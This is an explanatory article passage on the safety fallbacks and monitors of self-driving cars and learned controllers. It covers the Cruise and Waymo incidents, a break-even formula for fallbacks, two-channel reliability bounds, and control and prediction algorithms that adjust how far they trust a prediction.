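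Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The taxi had lost track of the woman. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the taxi was also wrong about which part of it had hit her and about its own position. The fallback therefore did what its designers intended after a minor side impact, although the car was in a different situation.

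A self-driving car needs more information to pull over safely than to stand still. Its system needs to determine what is around and beneath the car, where the car is, and whether it can still steer. A collision makes all of this less certain, because it can damage sensors or leave a person where no sensor can detect them. A cautious rule would let the car move after a collision only if the system had positive evidence that nobody was underneath.

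Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the cars could try to pull over when they should have stayed still, particularly after hitting a person low on the ground in front of them. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the October 2 collision.

The company faced much wider consequences, only partly because of the fallback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledges that the department said the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing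 report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### A fallback that stayed still when it should have moved

On December 20, 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening.

Waymo explained after the power cut that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first asked the company's remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

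The rule depended on somebody answering quickly, which is realistic when a single set of lights fails. Suppose that 50 people each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 requests a minute. Ten cars that send requests at the same time all get an answer within half a minute, but if 1,000 do, the last one waits for ten minutes in the middle of the road, and the cars behind it may be waiting for answers too.

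Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It announced a software update that would tell the cars about power cuts, so they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

Stopping is usually the safest response for a single car, at least for a short time. But a stationary car can block an ambulance or strand its passengers on a railway crossing, and hundreds of them can block traffic across a city. Testing the fallback in one car at a time cannot reveal this last problem, so companies that run large fleets should also simulate what happens when the same event triggers the fallback in every car at once, including how long the cars would have to wait for help and whether they could clear the road without it.

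## Calculating whether the floor is worth its cost

The two incidents in San Francisco show that a fallback can cause harm as well as prevent it. Whether it is worth having depends on how often it does each, and on what the results cost. Suppose that over a fixed distance, such as 1,000 miles,

- p is the number of failures the learned policy would cause on its own;
- m is the share of these that the fallback misses;
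- q is the number of new failures the fallback causes;
- L is the cost of a failure;
- f is the number of needless interventions;
- c is the cost of each needless intervention.

Without the fallback, failures cost pL. With it, they cost (pm + q)L, and needless interventions cost a further fc. The fallback therefore pays when

L(p(1 − m) − q) > fc

For example, if a learned policy would fail 10 times without the fallback, and the fallback misses one of these failures and causes another, it prevents a net eight failures. If it also intervenes needlessly 200 times, it is worth using when a failure is more than 25 times as bad as a needless intervention. If q is larger than p(1 − m), the fallback causes more failures than it prevents, so it isn't worth using at any value of L.

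The right-hand side should also include performance lost when the fallback doesn't intervene, such as when the learned policy drives slowly so that a weak fallback could still take over safely.

### Applying the formula to SafetyNet

In the simulation by Vitelli and colleagues, the rule-based layer prevented 86.9 collisions per 1,000 miles on balance and added 63.1 passive events. The net figure doesn't show how many collisions the layer missed and how many it caused, but the formula needs only the difference. Vitelli and colleagues did not count needless interventions, so the extra passive events have to stand in for them. The layer then pays if

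86.9L > 63.1c

The layer is worth using unless a passive event is worse than about 1.4 collisions, which is hard to imagine, since a passive event only means that the car is driving too slowly. The layer also reduced close calls and uncomfortable braking, which the calculation leaves out.

However, the simulation may underestimate q. The simulated road users could slow down to avoid the car, so a vehicle behind it would rarely hit it when it braked for no reason, but real drivers do not always react in time.

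### If collisions were 100 times rarer

SafetyNet's network crashed far more often than a planner that a company would use without a safety driver. Suppose collisions were 100 times rarer, both with and without the layer, and nothing else changed. The layer would prevent 0.869 collisions per 1,000 miles but still add 63.1 passive events. It would then be worth using only if a collision were more than about 73 times as bad as a passive event.

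The layer would probably be worth its cost. If a passive event delays one passenger by 30 seconds, and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the event costs about 17 cents. The layer then pays for itself if a collision costs more than about $12. At $10,000 per collision, it would pay for itself if it prevented at least one collision every 950,000 miles. These prices are assumptions, but the conclusion for collisions 100 times rarer would hold even if both were wrong by a factor of ten.

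The assumption that nothing else changes is less realistic. A better planner would need fewer corrections, so the layer might make the car passive less often. But a better planner would not remove the needless interventions that come from wrong predictions about other road users. With fewer necessary interventions, a larger share of the total would be needless.

The fallback could also miss a larger share of the remaining failures. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the controller safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe.

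More training can make a car crash more often even though its controller fails less often. This happens when training removes failures that the monitor would have caught and introduces a few that it misses. Suppose a controller fails 100 times in a million miles and the monitor misses 10% of these failures, so the car crashes 10 times. If more training halves the failures but the monitor now misses 30% of them, the car crashes 15 times.

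Engineers therefore have to measure the fallback's effect again whenever they retrain the policy. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that correspond closely to the parts of the formula. Safety gain is the difference in safety between the system with its monitor and the system without it, and is negative if the monitor makes the system less safe. Residual hazard is the danger that remains despite the monitor, and availability cost is how much the monitor reduces normal operation.

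### Too few failures to count

As failures become rarer, p and m become harder to measure. If a system passes n independent tests in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Engineers therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that the system fails at most once in 10,000 uses.

That is roughly the most that testing can achieve, according to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). The tests must also present each situation as often as it occurs in real use, and the testers need a reliable way to recognise a wrong response.

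Aviation has a much stricter target of about one failure per billion flight hours for the most dangerous kinds of failure. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours. If a catastrophic failure could begin in 100 ways, each must occur at a rate of about one per billion hours to keep the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's lifetime to no more than one. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, 300 times the fleet's total flying hours.

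Measuring m, the share of failures that a fallback misses, is even harder, because the fallback is tested only when the learned policy fails. If the policy fails ten times and the fallback catches all ten, m could still be as high as 26%. To show that m is below 1%, the fallback must catch about 300 failures without missing any. The better the policy, the longer it takes to collect that many. Engineers can provoke failures in a simulator, but these may not resemble the ones that occur on the road.

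### Doubt about a simple fallback

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way around this problem for a fallback that is simple enough to be perfect. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 demands (situations in which the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

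You can multiply the failure rates of two such systems to find how often both fail together only if their failures are independent. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that failures usually are not independent, because some situations are difficult for both programs.

Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that each of two complex programs fails on 10% of the difficult demands and on none of the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. On a difficult demand, both fail with a probability of at least 1% if nothing else connects them. Over all demands, they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplication suggests. In general, the probability that both fail is

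p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each program fails on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. Engineers rarely know it.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking a different question about the simple system. Instead of estimating how often it fails, they estimate the probability u that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. They then show that the probability of both systems failing is at most p_A × u:

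1. The reactor stays in danger only if both systems fail.
2. A perfect simple system never fails, so both can fail only if the simple system is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that the complex system fails *and* the simple one is imperfect.
4. A simple system is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. Learning that it is imperfect reveals nothing about whether the present demand is a difficult one for the complex system. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

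If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. This bound holds however often an imperfect simple system would fail. Evidence that the simple system is perfect can come from analysing its design and proving properties of its code, without waiting for the complex system to fail.

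The 1% means that about one in 100 simple systems developed and checked in this way would contain a fault, not that the simple system fails on one demand in 100. If an operator's simple system does contain a fault, the pair may fail as often as the complex system alone.

If the monitor and fallback were perfect, m would be zero, so u is an upper limit on the expected value of m. A formal proof does not make u zero, since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of u between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience estimating such probabilities in practice.

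The argument also applies to some fallbacks much better than others. A proven rule for braking in front of a stationary obstacle could plausibly be perfect on a road with known grip. SafetyNet's layer relies on predictions of what other road users will do, which are more accurate in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby note that how well a monitor's rule matches the real danger is a matter of reliability, not perfection. Situations in which people behave unpredictably are probably difficult for the learned planner too, so the covariance has to be counted again.

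### Shared sensors and other common causes

Even a perfect fallback can fail together with the learned policy if both depend on the same faulty part or the same mistaken assumption. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a separate probability C that a common cause disables both systems. The probability of failure is then at most

C + (1 − C)p_A u

With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and u at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes. If engineers reduce both p_A and u to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total only halves. More work on the fallback's code would then barely lower the total. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

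In a self-driving car, the most obvious common cause is perception. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* warns against blindly trusting learned perception in safety-critical decisions. SafetyNet's network and its rule-based checks receive the positions of other road users from the same perception system. If that system misses a cyclist, even a perfect collision check will approve a path through the cyclist. If 10% of a planner's failures begin with errors like this, m is at least 10%, however carefully engineers verify the checks.

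Nuclear plants reduce this risk by having separate systems measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. A car's fallback could have its own radar. This would lower m, but false radar readings would cause needless interventions, so the extra sensor has to pass the same break-even test.

Attempts to prevent false alarms can create a common cause. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, with the healthier one in charge. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps.

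A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored such warnings unless both control computers met its criteria for failure, and they did not. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had better data. The crew noticed the problem and landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the fault much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

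### When the fallback acts without need

A monitor can miss a danger only when the main controller has already gone wrong, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of error in one formula. In the notation used above, the expected cost per hour is at most

L(M₁ + pu₁) + c(M₂ + gu₂)

Here p is the main controller's failure rate per hour. The monitor has probability u₁ of containing a fault that makes it miss failures and probability u₂ of containing one that makes it act needlessly. A monitor with the second kind of fault acts needlessly g times an hour. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and needless actions caused by shared parts.

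The first bracket multiplies the doubt about the monitor by the main controller's low failure rate, which doesn't appear in the second. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider u₁ = 1 in 1,000 enough for a large reduction in missed failures, but say that u₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million if needless actions are costly. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely act needlessly, u₂ can also be about 1 in 1,000.

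The cost c also depends on when the needless action happens. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when a monitor detected roll-rate readings above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such readings physically implausible, so it handled them as a failed data connection and reset the connection. The main cockpit displays temporarily went blank while the pilots needed them for the recovery.

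The readings were correct, and the monitor had worked as specified. Resetting the connection in level flight would have been a minor nuisance, but the conditions that set off the false alarm also made it dangerous. An estimate of c based on ordinary flights would therefore have been far too low. The same is likely to apply to many monitors that react to unusual conditions.

### Ski rental with an unreliable forecast

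The break-even formula requires an estimate of how often the learned policy fails. Research on *algorithms with predictions* offers ways to limit the damage from bad predictions without assuming anything about how often they are wrong. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. A skier who knew the length would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least b days, and otherwise rent throughout.

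Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and then buy, where b is the price of skis divided by the daily rent. This never costs more than twice what a skier with perfect foresight would pay. If b is 10, for example, the skier pays at most 9 + 10 = 19 days' rent, when perfect foresight would have reduced that to 10.

A skier who trusts a forecast of the season's length pays the least possible if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is three days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 units in rent instead of 10, and a longer season would increase the overpayment without limit.

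*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, first presented at a conference in 2018) offers a compromise using a number λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day λb. If it is shorter, the skier waits until day b/λ to buy, with both day numbers rounded up. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the ideal amount if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that amount however wrong it is.

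With λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. If skis cost 10 units and the forecast is for a long season, the skier rents for four days and buys on day 5, for a total of 14 units. If the season is long, the ideal cost is 10 units, so the skier pays 1.4 times the ideal. In the worst case, the season ends on day 5. Renting throughout would have cost 5 units, so the skier pays 2.8 times the ideal.

If the forecast is for a short season, the skier rents until day 20 and then buys. This costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, but if the season lasts 20 days or more, the skier pays 19 units in rent and 10 for the skis, or 2.9 times the ideal amount.

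Forecasts don't have to be exact for the lower limit to apply, as long as they are on the correct side of b. Suppose this happens in a share r of seasons. Averaging the two limits gives r(1 + λ) + (1 − r)(1 + 1/λ), which is below 2 when r is greater than 1/(1 + λ). Judged by these limits alone, the forecast is worth using only if it is right at least this often:

| λ | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit in the worst case | Accuracy needed to beat the rule without a forecast |
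|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No difference |

Choosing the purchase day at random, with suitable probabilities, improves both limits. For λ = 0.5 and expensive skis, Kumar and colleagues' random rule costs on average at most 1.27 times the ideal amount when the forecast is right and about 2.54 times in the worst case. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows how the skier can adjust λ over many seasons while also learning to make better forecasts.

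The worst-case limit is a floor on performance that limits cost to a multiple of the ideal cost. Unlike the floor that Simplex provides, it does not exclude any outcome. A limit on cost is enough for a skier, who can only lose money.

### Trusting predictions in control

A mistake in control is harder to contain, because it changes the state from which every later decision starts. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies linear systems that outside disturbances push off course, such as a drone in gusty wind. A standard controller reacts only to the current state, while a second controller also uses predicted disturbances to plan ahead. The second achieves the lowest possible cost when the predictions are right, but its cost ratio has no upper limit when they are wrong.

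One solution is to trust the predictions until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignore them permanently. This is optimal if the predictions are perfect, and almost as good as the best method without predictions if they are bad. But the proof only works if the threshold is tiny, so the system would discard predictions that were slightly wrong but still useful.

Li and colleagues therefore add only a share λ of the correction that the predictions suggest. (Here λ = 1 means full trust, the opposite of the ski example.) Their upper limit on cost is lowest when

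λ = OPT/(OPT + Cε)

where OPT is the cost with perfect foresight, ε is the accumulated prediction error and C is now a constant of the system. With no error, λ should be 1. When Cε equals OPT, it should be 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the error grows.

The prediction error is not known in advance, so the controller keeps choosing the λ that would have worked best so far. The upper bound on its cost then levels off as predictions get worse, but the bound also includes a term that is small only if the disturbances and predictions change slowly.

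Mixing two complete controllers can be dangerous, even if each works well alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, proved that the mixture can be unstable. A small example shows why. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y, that should both be zero:

- Under one controller, the next x is 4y and the next y is 0.
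- Under the other, the next x is 0 and the next y is 4x.
- Under an equal mixture, the next x is 2y and the next y is 2x.

Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps, but with the mixture the errors double at every step. Averaging the outputs of a learned policy and a proven fallback can therefore make a system unstable even when the fallback alone would have kept it stable.

The 2022 method gives the learned policy some weight at first and only ever reduces it, shifting gradually towards a linear controller when stability requires it. Li, Yang and colleagues prove that the system then stays stable, provided that the part of the dynamics missing from the linear model is small enough. They also prove a limit on the cost ratio, but only if the learned policy is close to the best one. In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, the learned policies did better when the pole started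 nearly upright, and the linear controller did better when it started at a large angle.

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends adjustable trust to nonlinear systems with constraints. The controller plans several steps ahead and can measure its prediction errors only later, so it adjusts its trust with a delay. Li proves an upper limit on the cost ratio, and for linear systems this limit is the best the approach can achieve.

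However, Li assumes that an action that satisfies the safety constraints under one prediction satisfies them under every possible prediction. This assumption fails if the road could be either dry or icy, because a car may be able to brake in time on a dry road but not on ice. The method protects against high costs from bad predictions, but engineers still need a separate way to keep the car out of the failure set.

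### How much return interventions can cost

If engineers know how often a filter intervenes, they can also try to limit how much return it costs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, published in May, gives this bound on the difference in return with and without a filter:

ηΔ/(1 − γ)

Here η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step, Δ is the most an override can change the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. If the filter intervenes with probability at most 2% at each step, Δ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the filter would reduce the return by at most 2% of that maximum.

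The proof assumes that rewards differ only at the steps where the filter intervenes, which is often false because an override also changes the states that follow. Suppose a filter stops a car from taking a motorway exit at the first step in 1% of runs and never intervenes otherwise. The override lowers the reward by 0.1 immediately, and the detour lowers it by 0.5 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1, but the actual average loss is about 0.5.

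The bound holds in general if Δ is instead the largest loss of return that a single override can cause, counting all later steps under the original policy. In the example, both Δ and the corrected bound are then about 50. This bound is of little use because it allows for such an override in 1% of cases at every step, while in the example it happens only at the first step. A low intervention rate therefore guarantees a small loss only if the system can recover quickly from each intervention.

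Tomashevskiy also tested a filter in four simulated driving tasks. The filter becomes stricter as the car uses up a fixed risk budget and as traffic gets denser. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, but the results do not include returns or intervention rates. They therefore do not test the bound and supply only the left-hand side of the break-even formula.
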